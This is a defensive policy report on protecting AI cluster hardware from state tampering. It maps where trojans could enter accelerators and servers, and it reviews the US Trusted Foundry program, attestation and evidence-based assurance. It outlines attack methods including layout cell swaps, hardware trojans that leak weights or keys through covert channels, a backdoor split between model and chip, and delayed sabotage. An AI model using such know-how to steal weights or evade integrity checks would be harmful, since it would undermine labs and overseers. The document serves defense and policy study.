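# Trusted hardware for AI clusters: supply-chain integrity and the lessons of the Trusted Foundry program

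## How AI servers are made and where a state could tamper with them

An AI cluster is a group of servers, often many thousands, that work together in a data center to train or run AI models. Specialized chips called accelerators do the heavy arithmetic. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). In a cluster, a lab most wants to protect a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and together make up the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, explains that a thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power to use the model without restriction. Encryption can protect weights on a disk or in a cable, but an accelerator must decrypt them to compute with them. The weights are then unencrypted inside equipment that the lab mostly did not design and almost never built.

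How far the lab should distrust that equipment depends on who is trying to steal the weights. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defined a security level for each. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for that level, describes the attacker as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use state infrastructure and access built up over decades.

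For tampering with hardware, the decades of access may matter more than the billion dollars. An agency that already has someone inside a chip factory does not have to recruit that person again, and RAND warns against judging a state's reach by what one attack would cost an outsider starting from nothing. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about how feasible supply-chain attacks are. The public record will not settle the question, since several of those experts said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that most organizations need not worry about hardware backdoors but makes an exception for those facing opponents of this class. To guard against such opponents, a buyer would need confidence in every firm along the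 supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, and it is unclear what could provide that confidence.

### From the design file to the repair bench

The change that worries chip buyers most is the hardware trojan. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on preventing such changes, defines it as an unauthorized modification of a chip that makes it work incorrectly or expose sensitive data. A trojan usually has a trigger, which is some rare condition inside the chip, and an effect, which follows when the condition occurs. The condition is too rare for testers to find reliably. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second needs about 585 years to try them all.

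Engineers at the design company first describe an accelerator's circuit in a hardware description language, adding ready-made circuit blocks bought from other firms. Software then translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and places and wires the gates to produce a layout file, the geometric drawing sent to the factory. *ATTRITION* (2022) describes this sequence in an appendix. The design stays with the company throughout, but the company does not control everything that goes into it. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists a rogue in-house designer, a purchased block and outside design software as ways for a trojan to enter. Purchased blocks are a problem because they may contain undocumented functions. *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes that no strict line separates a trojan from an honest design flaw that appears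 only under rare conditions. The main difference is intent, which a circuit diagram does not show, so a state that plants a trojan resembling a mistake can still plausibly deny responsibility after someone finds it.

The layout file next goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. NVIDIA owns no foundry; its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many chips. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit on the wafer with light. Anyone who alters the file before then, whether in transit, in the foundry's file storage or while working there as an engineer, alters the chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who swaps one standard cell, a small prefabricated piece of logic, for another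 from the same library. One person with access to the files can do this alone, because the normal production line then prints the change into the chip, where no software update can remove it.

Threat ratings by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) suggest that design is the more dangerous of these two stages. Their white paper from the US standards institute NIST, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, rates the threat of trojan insertion at 10 when the designer, integrator (who combines the bought and in-house blocks) and manufacturer all conspire, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows which inputs are rare enough to serve as a trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to squeeze extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The ratings only rank the threats, and the argument about manufacturers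 looks weaker given the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues describe, which replace circuitry and need not add any.

Packaging follows fabrication and joins the processor to its memory in one sealed unit. NVIDIA buys the memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a trojan circuit into a chip after this point. That seems right for a single piece of silicon, but the package contains several, each with its own designers and factory, and every weight that the processor uses passes through the memory. Testing comes next, and a corrupt tester could approve altered chips. Someone then loads the chip with its secret data, a step known as provisioning. At this stage, a state could benefit from copying the chip's secret keys, which would let another device pass for the genuine one, but it would gain nothing by rewiring the chip.

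Contract manufacturers mount the finished packages on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. NVIDIA uses Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, among others. The board also carries parts including power regulators, network chips and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the server even when its main processor is off. An assembler can replace a component, add a small circuit or reroute a trace, the copper line that carries a signal. *SenTrojan* (2026) lists these changes for sensors, and they would work much the same way on a server board. NVIDIA may not notice such changes, since its subcontractors help procure the components. The company's *2026 Annual Report* lists as a business risk that suppliers, or their suppliers, may change products without its qualification.

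Freight companies, customs officers and warehouse staff hold the rack on its way to the data center. They cannot change the design of its chips, but with a few hours alone they could swap a board or rewrite its firmware, the low-level software stored in the device. Technicians, who may work for the vendor, then handle the machine during installation. The supply chain continues after that, because a large cluster constantly needs spare parts and sends faulty ones away for repair. Each replacement board has its own delivery history, and boards returned from repair have been in someone else's hands.

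### Four attackers, and how far a change spreads

A single disloyal employee is the easiest of these attackers to picture. The employer is honest, colleagues might notice, and the employee can change only what passes through his or her hands. Ordinary precautions help, such as having a second person approve each change or comparing the layout file before and after transfer.

Those precautions do less against an intruder in a supplier's computers, who may control the machine that makes the comparison. The supplier would then vouch in good faith for a compromised product. In the best-known software case, hackers broke into SolarWinds and put malicious code into an update that went out to thousands of networks in 2020. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which recounts that case, also cites malware that reached TSMC in 2018 through an outside IT provider. That malware was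 ransomware, and the report gives no sign that anyone altered a chip, but a state would want the same way in. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) demonstrated a more specialized route, in which a crafted design file looks harmless but runs the attacker's code on the engineer's machine when a vulnerable design program opens it.

If a supplier's own government compels it to tamper with hardware, its managers can assign the work to trusted staff, adjust the test program and sign the paperwork. The records and checks then come from the same organization that made the change. RAND notes that labs will find model weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against organizations within their borders. Hardware at a foundry or assembler in such a country is surely harder to protect too.

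In interdiction, an agency intercepts a shipment and tampers with it without help from the factory. The agency has to find the right crate, open it, make its changes and send it on before the delay attracts attention. Because the chips are already sealed in their packages, it alters boards or firmware, or swaps in whole replacement parts. Its advantage is that it knows from the shipping address where the equipment is going.

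Tampering falls into two kinds, depending on whether the attacker needs to know that address. A change to the design or the masks reaches every unit made from them, so the attacker doesn't need to know which chips a lab will receive, and the lab's whole cluster will carry the flaw. But the change is more likely to be discovered, because thousands of other customers also hold the evidence, perhaps including the attacker's own government. A change aimed at one buyer leaves almost no evidence elsewhere, but someone has to make it box by box, or at least batch by batch.

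Tampering with individual servers and tampering with chip masks call for opposite kinds of inspection. If an agency has altered 10 servers out of 10,000 and the buyer takes apart 100 at random, there is about a 90 percent chance that all 100 are clean. If the agency had altered the masks instead, inspecting one server would be enough, provided that the inspection could detect the change. Comparing servers with each other would not reveal it, because they would all have the same change. The buyer would need a golden reference, which is a design file or sample that it has reason to think clean. A careful attacker can also combine the two approaches by putting a trojan in every chip and choosing a trigger that only the target will receive.

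### What tampered hardware could do in a cluster

RAND confined its study to theft. Later proposals cover more threats. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage, which correspond closely to the confidentiality, integrity and availability that Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect.

To steal a secret through hardware, an attacker must read it and get it out of the building. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) presents a trojan that does both by reading weights directly from a chip's memory and hiding a few bytes in each radio frame the chip transmits. The attack requires a chip with a built-in radio, which data-center GPUs lack, so a trojan in a cluster would need another exit, such as a network card or the BMC. Leaking a model with *N* weights of *p* bits each takes *Np*/(8*B*) frames at *B* bytes per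 frame. At 100 bytes per frame, a trillion 8-bit weights would take ten billion frames, while a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one. A spy who can obtain an encrypted copy of the weights by other means would therefore do better to have the hardware leak the key, and limits on outgoing traffic that would prevent the theft of a whole model do little to stop that.

A hardware trojan can corrupt a model's outputs without sending any data out. *FINN-Tro* (2026) cites an earlier trojan in an AMD Xilinx accelerator that intercepted selected model parameters as the chip loaded them and caused wrong classifications, using 0.24 percent extra circuitry. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between a model and a chip, so that the model seems clean until it runs on the altered hardware. Making a large language model give one chosen false answer would be harder than causing a wrong classification, because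 the chip designer would have to anticipate a good deal about a model that may not exist until years after the masks are finished. Corrupting training is cruder, but the damage could last longer, because errors that enter the weights stay there when the lab moves the model to clean machines.

Stopping the machines is probably the easiest of the three. A counter reaching a certain value could trigger the shutdown, with no message from outside. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a slower version, in which a foundry or block vendor alters the arithmetic units so that they pass the design company's tests after manufacture but wear out early, producing errors as they age. An operator would have trouble telling this from an accidental defect in a batch.

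### What a buyer can know about a machine

A buyer needs to establish both the provenance of hardware and its integrity. Provenance is the documented record of who designed, made, handled and shipped the hardware. Integrity means that the device is what its designer specified, with nothing added, removed or changed. Provenance doesn't prove integrity, though people readily assume it does. In the cell-swap attack, every document is accurate because the right company designed the chip and the right foundry made it, but one person edited a file in between. Missing provenance doesn't prove tampering either. NVIDIA acknowledges that its products appear on an unauthorized gray market, and a GPU bought there may have no usable history but still be exactly as it left the factory.

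Provenance is hard to establish. In the workshop behind Plexal and GCSCC's paper, 78 percent of participants said their organization had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The group was small (18 people answered the preparatory survey), and the question covered software and data as well as hardware. Integrity is harder to establish, since nobody can rule out every possible change to billions of transistors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a more modest standard for hardware that verifies AI agreements: tampering should leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, even if no one can make it impossible.

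Modern accelerators can supply some evidence of their integrity through attestation, in which the device signs a statement of its identity and of the firmware and settings it is running. Attestation depends on a root of trust, the small part of the device that the owner trusts without further proof and that checks everything started after it. The root of trust usually relies on a device identity key, a secret unique to each chip and fixed in it during manufacture. A remote computer checks the signature, through certificates that lead back to the chipmaker, before it sends any model weights. This check can expose altered firmware or a crude counterfeit. But the statement covers only what the root of trust measures, and a few swapped cells elsewhere in the silicon leave the firmware measurements unchanged. If someone tampered with the root of trust itself, or copied the key during provisioning,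 the signature will still verify but will no longer show that the device is genuine and unaltered.

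## The Trusted Foundry program and its limits

Attestation can only extend trust from a chip that someone already has reason to trust. The US Defense Department has spent more than twenty years trying to buy such chips. Through its Trusted Foundry program, it orders custom circuits from companies in the United States after vetting their owners, staff and procedures. The program's founders did not believe that anyone could reliably find a malicious change in a finished chip, so they tried to prevent tampering during manufacturing.

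### From a government plant to IBM and GlobalFoundries

The Pentagon was once such a large customer that American chipmakers built what it asked for. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) puts its share of the market at over 50 percent in the mid-1960s. The government also had its own plants for secret work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, opened one in 1990 and had the company National Semiconductor run it, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). Chip factories become outdated quickly, and within about a decade the NSA's plant could no longer make the circuits that weapons designers and spy agencies needed. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Defense Secretary, reported in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that keeping the plant modern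 looked prohibitively expensive.

On October 10, 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz set out a strategy for trusted circuits. He told officials to identify suitable factories, work out which products needed them, find a source for the near term, start research, and keep the commercial chip industry healthy. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA founded the Trusted Foundry program around a contract with IBM, the near-term source, and the NSA set up a Trusted Access Program Office to run the program.

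The contract could last ten years if the government renewed it every year. Under its "take-or-pay" terms, the government paid in advance for a year's access to the factory and lost whatever it didn't use. The access covered prototypes, production runs and licensed circuit blocks, and officials could trade one for another as long as the total stayed the same. IBM also promised two years' warning before it retired a manufacturing process, so weapons programs could place a last order.

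IBM won a follow-on contract of the same kind, for one year with ten yearly options. At an October 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Jackie Speier asked why the Pentagon had accepted such a weak commitment. Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineer, answered that there had been only one bidder and that these were the terms it would agree to (hearing transcript: *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security*, 2015).

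By 2007 the program had grown beyond foundries, and the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, had begun to accredit design, assembly, testing and packaging firms as trusted suppliers. Blessing points out that these firms could use the status when bidding but were not guaranteed orders. A 2012 Pentagon instruction gave the status some commercial value by requiring military programs to buy their custom chips from accredited suppliers.

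IBM was losing about $750 million a year on chipmaking, by one official's account. In October 2014 it announced that GlobalFoundries would take over the business, and the deal closed in July 2015. GlobalFoundries had American factories but belonged to Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. The sale voided the security clearances of both IBM plants, according to an Air Force official at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). The plants lost their trusted status even though many of the same people were still running the same processes. DMEA gave them an interim accreditation, and an IBM unit outside the sale continued to oversee their security.

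GlobalFoundries took over the contract, which could be renewed yearly until 2023. In 2018 it abandoned processes smaller than 12 nanometers, and the next year it sold one of its New York plants to ON Semiconductor. The Pentagon still signed a new ten-year contract with the company in September 2023, with a ceiling of $3.1 billion. Under it, Blessing writes, GlobalFoundries supplies securely made chips at 12 nanometers and larger, and access to its design tools and circuit libraries.

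### What accreditation covers

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust by the integrity of the people and processes that design, make and distribute a chip, not by testing the chip. An accredited supplier must keep an assured chain of custody, guard against supply disruptions, prevent deliberate or accidental tampering, and protect the design from attempts to copy it or probe it for weaknesses.

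DMEA accredits companies for eight services: design, aggregation, brokerage, mask manufacturing, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, and testing. In October 2015 the program had 72 suppliers, 22 of them foundries, offering 153 services between them. A customer who wants protection at every stage has to use several firms. For example, the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists General Dynamics in Arizona for design, GlobalFoundries in Vermont for masks and wafers, and DPA Components in California for packaging and testing. Suppliers also hold a grade, and the one companies advertise is Category 1A, which Defense and Munitions describes as the highest.

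The original program covered much less. The Defense Science Board considered design and mask making very high-risk because the people who do that work have direct access to the design files. It also rated the delivery of finished chips very high-risk. Yet the IBM contract protected only the steps under the foundry's control. Accrediting designers and mask makers closed most of that gap. Making masks at the foundry, as the Vermont plant does, helps further because the layout file does not have to go to another company.

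Suppliers need security clearances for their sites and staff. At IBM, the clearances went up to Secret, the middle of the three main US levels, and the number of people who needed one depended on how automated the plant was. A modern fab moves wafers in sealed carriers with little human handling, so relatively few people need clearance. Unclassified parts went through the same accountability controls as classified ones.

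At the 2015 hearing, Representative Austin Scott asked whether the Pentagon kept quality inspectors at chip foundries, as it does at weapons factories, and whether anyone checked the chips on arrival. Baldwin said no. She explained that DMEA inspects whether a company has the right safeguards and then gives it "sort of a seal of approval." The customer trusts each later batch because the company had good procedures at DMEA's last inspection.

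Officials certified factories rather than chips because the Defense Science Board had concluded that nobody could add trust to a chip after fabrication. Neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering would reliably reveal an alteration. According to an appendix to the board's study, Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a chip-industry research consortium, thought that testing a chip's signals exhaustively probably belonged to a class of problems that computers cannot solve in any practical time. Imaging the chip would require nanometer detail through the packaging and upper layers. Ten years later Brett Hamilton, who led the Navy's work on trusted chips, told Congress that a hidden kill switch might need 1,000 transistors, while the largest commercial chip at the time had 20 billion.

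### Which attackers the rules stop

Accreditation protects best against tampering ordered by a supplier's own government, because an accredited company operates under US law and officials have examined its owners. Accreditation also gives fair protection against interdiction while a chip moves between accredited firms. That protection ends when the chip leaves for a board assembler, since none of the eight services covers circuit boards or servers.

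Accredited companies are harder for a network intruder to break into, particularly when the target is a classified design. But the intruder may not need to, because designers buy circuit blocks from outside suppliers. The owners of these blocks treat the documentation as proprietary, and participants in the National Academies workshop complained that the Pentagon rarely received it, even for parts as sensitive as random number generators, on which encryption depends.

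The program is also vulnerable to disloyal employees. Clearances keep out applicants with obvious foreign ties or debts, and access controls limit what one person can reach, but several of the most damaging spies in American history held high clearances for years. An accredited engineer who made the kind of cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues studied would be changing a file they had permission to open. A clearance might even help a state that already has someone in place, because it makes everyone else less suspicious of that person.

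Pentagon officials conceded much of this. Hamilton told the House Armed Services Committee that a threat exists "no matter what the source." Officials described accreditation as one layer of protection among several. Engineers could keep doubtful components away from a system's critical functions, or add sensors that shut down a part behaving abnormally. A federation of government laboratories, formed the year before, could also examine chips, but only for some customers. Hamilton said the Pentagon could not solve the problem by testing, with hundreds of thousands of parts in use. For most accredited chips, then, the supplier's procedures were the only check on its own employees.

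### One supplier for everything advanced

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had a different complaint. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) testified for the GAO that the Pentagon had planned for malicious content getting into chips and for secrets getting out, but not for the possible loss of its only advanced supplier. The program had 64 suppliers in August 2014, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technologies the Pentagon needed. Industry officials told the auditors that customers had made little use of the other suppliers.

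Officials had known of the danger for about a decade, according to the GAO, but began to assess it only after IBM announced the sale. The Defense Science Board had called the foundry contracts a temporary measure in 2005, when the first one was a year old. It counted 16 advanced fabs in the United States, most of them built for a single type of memory or processor, and thought that one, or at most three, could make trusted custom chips for the military. It also complained that the Pentagon had no overall vision of its future needs and dealt with supply problems as they came up.

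At the time of the sale, 139 government programs were using the former IBM plants, and 120 of them required trusted chips. Officials estimated the cost of losing access at over $1 billion during the hearing, but at hundreds of millions in their written answers afterward. The difference suggests that nobody had calculated the cost very carefully. Defense contractors told the GAO that redesigning their chips for another factory, if one existed, would take years. In November 2015 the Pentagon asked its agencies to set aside money for lifetime purchases of the chips most at risk.

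The defenders replied that the government had no legal power to keep a company in a money-losing business, and that supply had not stopped. Mak doubted that access would last even another year, but the officials were right that it would, and the plants kept supplying them. Over the longer run, though, the auditors' concern was justified. Four years after IBM decided to sell, GlobalFoundries, on which the Pentagon now depended, decided to stop developing smaller chips. The Pentagon had no more say in that decision than in IBM's.

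### Old processes and small orders

In 2005 the leading commercial process was 90 nanometers, and IBM could supply it. At a hearing ten years later, Mak still defined "leading-edge" as 90 nanometers or smaller, while Hamilton said the state of the art was 10 nanometers. In 2017 the accredited fab's most advanced process was 32 nanometers, about three generations behind the best commercial plants.

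Access to advanced processes matters less for many weapons. The Defense Science Board noted that missiles take so long to develop that their chips are often ordinary or obsolete by the time production starts. The Pentagon then has trouble finding anyone who still makes the old ones. Officials added that smaller transistors can make some analog circuits worse. But they also said that radar and electronic warfare depend on advanced processes, because those systems have to analyze large amounts of data in real time. AI accelerators need advanced processes far more than those systems do, so the points about missiles and analog circuits don't help someone who wants to buy accelerators.

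The gap comes mostly from the size of the Pentagon's orders. The Defense Science Board estimated that the military accounted for $3.6 billion of the $214 billion spent on chips worldwide in 2004, or between 1 and 2 percent. By 2016 Radack and colleagues put the share at just under 1 percent. After visiting chip companies to ask how the Pentagon could get better access, they reported that an advanced fab processes 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. They expected the next generation of fabs to cost over $10 billion and stay at the leading edge for about five years. The program was paying contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services, a rate at which it would take about 150 years to pay for one such fab.

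Small orders bring such a factory little revenue and disrupt its work. Machines stand idle while staff set them up for a new product, and a small customer can need as much engineering help as a large one. Accreditation adds further costs. Commercial chip companies employ many people who are not US citizens and move work among sites in different countries, and the program's rules make both difficult. The companies told Radack and colleagues that they would gladly serve the government if it pooled its orders and behaved more like a commercial customer.

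Defenders of the program argued that trusted chips are cheap compared with what they protect. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Ensuring Access to Trusted State-of-the-Art Microelectronics*, the former Pentagon official John Young made this case by pointing to the nearly $1 trillion that the department would spend on essential defense systems over a decade. Ten years of the program at $65 million a year comes to less than a tenth of one percent of that. Baldwin also told Congress that the prices were comparable to what commercial customers would pay for similarly small orders. Both arguments are fair replies to the criticism that the program was wasteful, but companies stayed away because the business was too small and the conditions too awkward, and a modest budget increase would not have changed either.

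Some advisers thought the Pentagon should not try to change the industry. Thomas Hartwick, a member of the 2005 task force, supported a trusted foundry but dissented from the group's proposals for financial support to chipmakers. He argued that the industry was healthy and profitable and that rebuilding its infrastructure was not the Defense Department's responsibility.

### The chips that the rule leaves out

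The requirement to use accredited suppliers applies only to custom chips, meaning those designed or adapted for a particular military use. A participant told the National Academies workshop that most of the chips in the Pentagon's critical systems were ordinary commercial products, which existing policy did not cover. Many were field-programmable gate arrays, whose logic the buyer configures after purchase. The two largest sellers of these arrays were American, but neither made them in the United States.

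The Defense Science Board partly justified the exemption by arguing that buying anonymously gives some protection, since a manufacturer that doesn't know which of its standard parts will end up in a missile can't easily choose the right ones to sabotage. The board admitted that this protection might not be enough.

An NVIDIA accelerator is a commercial product of this kind, and even the Pentagon could buy one without using an accredited foundry. The anonymity argument is weaker for AI labs. A few companies buy a large part of the world's accelerators, so an attacker who altered every copy could be fairly sure of reaching them. The board also found that even the main contractors on a weapon system had little idea where its chips came from, since subcontractors chose them. A lab that buys complete racks knows similarly little about where the smaller chips on their circuit boards came from.

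### Why officials turned to evidence about the chip

Around 2020 the Pentagon began to move from accrediting factories toward asking for evidence about the chips themselves, wherever they were made. The most immediate reason was that GlobalFoundries had stopped developing processes beyond 12 nanometers. Allowing custom chips only from accredited fabs now excluded the processes that the most demanding military systems would need.

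A government fab was not a realistic substitute. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reported that a later Defense Science Board task force had rejected the idea because of the capital cost. The task force wanted access to advanced commercial foundries through a strategy that did not rely on trust alone. Radack and colleagues also pointed out that military systems use too many kinds of chip for any single plant to make them all.

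The IBM sale had also exposed a weakness in the method. The plants' clearances lapsed when their owner changed, although nothing had happened to the chips. Ownership would have mattered less if there had been a way to measure whether a chip was sound. In March 2016, Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the National Academies workshop that "the trusted foundry era is over" for advanced chips.

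Researchers were working on several replacements. One was split manufacturing, in which one foundry makes the lower layers of a chip and another adds the rest, so the first never sees the complete design. DARPA was developing a tiny tag inside a chip's package to prove where the chip came from. Hamilton wanted contracts to require suppliers to hand over design files, because inspectors work much faster when they know what a chip should look like. In this report's terms, the tag addresses provenance and the design files address integrity. Of the two, only the design files would help against a change made inside the genuine factory.

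SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) quotes the House Armed Services Committee as writing that the Pentagon was considering "commercial, non-trusted sources" while still hoping to ensure trust. The committee wanted to better understand what protections the commercial market actually had. One workshop participant objected that the department seemed to be moving from trusted hardware to trusted software, and argued that engineers could make software more assured without making it trustworthy.

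The Pentagon originally chose to accredit factories because its advisers thought that testing could not find a careful alteration, and Hamilton was still warning about the limits of testing in 2015. Inspection did improve in those years, but the order of events suggests that officials changed course mainly because they had run out of advanced factories to accredit. Evidence about a chip is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and changing the policy did not improve those tests.

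Congress gave the change a legal footing in section 224 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. It required the Defense Secretary to set supply-chain security standards by January 1, 2021, and extended the requirements to all the microelectronics the department bought, including commercial chips. According to Blessing, the department took until 2025 to issue an instruction requiring officials to base decisions about microelectronics on evidence of assurance, chiefly for cases where no trusted supplier is available.

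### The Pentagon's orders beside one AI lab's

Baldwin's figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips the program bought. A chip measuring 3 by 4 millimeters could cost less than $290 in one kind of production run and over $3,300 in another. If the program had spent its entire $65 million a year on such chips, it would have bought between about 20,000 and 220,000 a year. The real number was probably lower, since much of the money went to masks and prototypes.

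An AI lab buys accelerators in similar numbers, but the chips are much larger. xAI opened its Memphis cluster in 2024 with 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and others have since built larger clusters. About 5,700 of the small military chips fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, so even 220,000 of them need only about 40 wafers, roughly an hour's output for a fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month. The processor in an NVIDIA H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, and a wafer holds around 60. Making 100,000 of these processors takes nearly 1,700 wafers before allowing for defects, and newer accelerators contain two processors of about that size.

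The difference in spending is larger. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion, about as much as the Pentagon may spend under its GlobalFoundries contract in ten years. A foundry would take an order of that size seriously, so AI labs don't share the Pentagon's weakness as a customer, at least when they act through NVIDIA, which places the orders. But no accredited factory could fill those orders. NVIDIA has made its recent accelerators on 4-nanometer-class processes, and a 12-nanometer plant can't produce them, however large the order.

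### The program in 2026

As of March 2026, DMEA was still running the program, and custom military chips still had to come from its accredited suppliers. Since February 2024, exceptions have required approval from the head of the military service or agency concerned. The list of factories has recovered somewhat from the losses of the last decade. Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* reported that GlobalFoundries' main New York fab, in Malta, had received Category 1A status. GlobalFoundries, the program's main contractor, had sold the former IBM plant in East Fishkill to onsemi. That plant received the same status in October 2024, according to SMT007 Magazine's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). SkyWater, whose Minnesota fab was first accredited in 2010, has added a packaging site in Florida.

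These plants suit the program's older purpose of supplying small numbers of custom chips for weapons that stay in service for decades. DMEA still advertises "leading edge foundry services," but the GlobalFoundries contract covers nothing below 12 nanometers, and the Pentagon has turned to Intel's Secure Enclave program for anything smaller. DMEA arranges contracts for government users, so a private lab could not simply place an order. In the early 2020s another Defense Science Board task force told the Pentagon that it urgently needed a microelectronics strategy, much as an earlier one had in 2005. Blessing concluded in November 2025 that the department was still unprepared for the next shock to the chip market.

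## Advanced chips made in the United States: Intel's Secure Enclave and TSMC Arizona

Intel and TSMC now make chips in Arizona on processes advanced enough for AI accelerators. Intel has up to $3 billion of public money to make chips securely for the US government, but nobody has announced an accelerator that Intel will make this way. TSMC makes processors for NVIDIA's accelerators near Phoenix, but the wafers then go to Taiwan for packaging. A lab still can't buy an accelerator whose processor, memory and packaging all come from American plants.

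Even if it could, the lab would need some reason to believe that those plants had made the chips faithfully. The Pentagon has been developing a method for this called quantifiable assurance, which relies on the records companies keep while designing and making a chip.

### Checking the records of production

The method came out of work on a military GPS receiver. Its developers needed a custom chip that no accredited factory could make, and the Pentagon refused to exempt them from the rule on trusted suppliers. They drew up a plan to limit the risks of using a commercial foundry, and officials approved it as a pilot. The designers also left the chip's military features to be loaded after manufacture, so that arms-export rules would not apply at the foundry. The effort took more than two years, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance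 Effort* (Coleman, 2023), which presents the findings of 27 experts whom the Air Force's chief scientist assembled at Congress's request.

Chip factories already record their work in great detail, because small variations ruin chips. Under quantifiable assurance, government reviewers obtain these records and search them for signs of tampering. They also want records from the design stage, including the circuit description, the results of the designers' own checks, the output of the design software and a review of any blocks bought from other firms. Designers can also arrange the gates and wires in ways that prevent or reveal malicious additions. Reviewers check the factory's records for any batch of wafers that sat for a few hours without explanation, when someone could have tampered with it. They also check whether the factory treated the batch differently from others or made more chips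 than the customer ordered.

A Pentagon program tried this on three chips, including a processor for spacecraft. Intel made two of them and GlobalFoundries made the third, all on processes several generations older than those used for AI accelerators. Both companies delivered the records, and nearly all the data that reviewers requested already existed. The exercise uncovered inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. But each company formatted its records differently, reviewers had to compare them by hand, and licenses restricted who could see them. The design files that the government received for the GPS chip lacked critical purchased blocks, which limited the government's ability to rebuild and check the design. A lab that asked NVIDIA for the same files would probably get less, since it has no law or weapons budget to support its request.

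The Pentagon's trial also covered only Level 1, the lowest of the NSA's three levels of assurance for custom chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* bases a chip's level on the national impact if the system fails and on how critical the chip is to that system. In the NSA's guides for programmable chips, Level 1 covers cheap attacks that use public technology and a single point of access (*DoD Microelectronics*, 2024), and Level 3 adds attacks that are technically feasible but expensive (*DoD Microelectronics*, 2023). An SL5 attacker with a billion dollars and years to spend belongs at Level 3.

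In August 2026 the NSA published its first guide for fully custom chips, again for Level 1, along with a catalog of threats. The catalog has 18 categories, from design requirements to purchased circuit blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The guide mainly addresses packages that hold a single piece of silicon. AI accelerators are modules with several chips, and Rambus, a company that sells chips and chip designs, notes that such modules fall outside the guide's main scope.

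### Disagreements over risk and replacement

Coleman's panel rated the risk of alteration as high during design, packaging, testing and configuration, but medium-low while a fab makes masks and wafers. It thought an attacker inside an advanced fab would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip undetected, and complained that the Pentagon had concentrated its protection there. NIST also rated design as riskier than manufacturing. Yet the cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues studied happens in the layout file, before the fab makes the masks, so the production line would run normally and a reviewer would find no unusual delay or reading.

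The panel heard classified briefings on threats, and its public critics lack that information. But its members included an Intel executive and a former Intel technology chief, and chipmakers have an interest in concluding that their fabs need no extra safeguards.

Production records should work best against a disloyal employee, who would have to make many separate logs agree. They work less well against a company acting on its government's orders, because the company itself supplies the records. They are also less effective against an intruder who controls the fab's databases.

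The congressional committee that requested the review thought quantifiable assurance was more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries, because it requires no classified buildings or cleared staff. The Pentagon had said that it could not plan a transition until the method had proved at least as protective as accreditation. The committee feared that this standard was impossible to meet, since it is hard to prove any security model. Coleman's panel wanted the Pentagon to use both methods, because it found that accreditation mainly protects secrets and assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice keeps the chip unaltered. The panel also disliked the name "quantifiable assurance", because it thought nobody can measure assurance.

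Official policy has followed the panel's compromise. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lists "evidence-based assurance" alongside accredited suppliers as a way to meet the military's needs. The evidence includes test results, security features, the handling of purchased circuit blocks and the use of an accredited supplier, so this method also relies partly on accreditation.

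### Splitting a chip between two fabs

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began funding split manufacturing in 2011 through its Trusted Integrated Chips program. A fab builds a chip from the bottom up, first the transistors, then a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. Under the program, an advanced foundry, possibly overseas, would make the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, and a trusted American plant would add the rest. Early test chips used a 130-nanometer process, which was already old.

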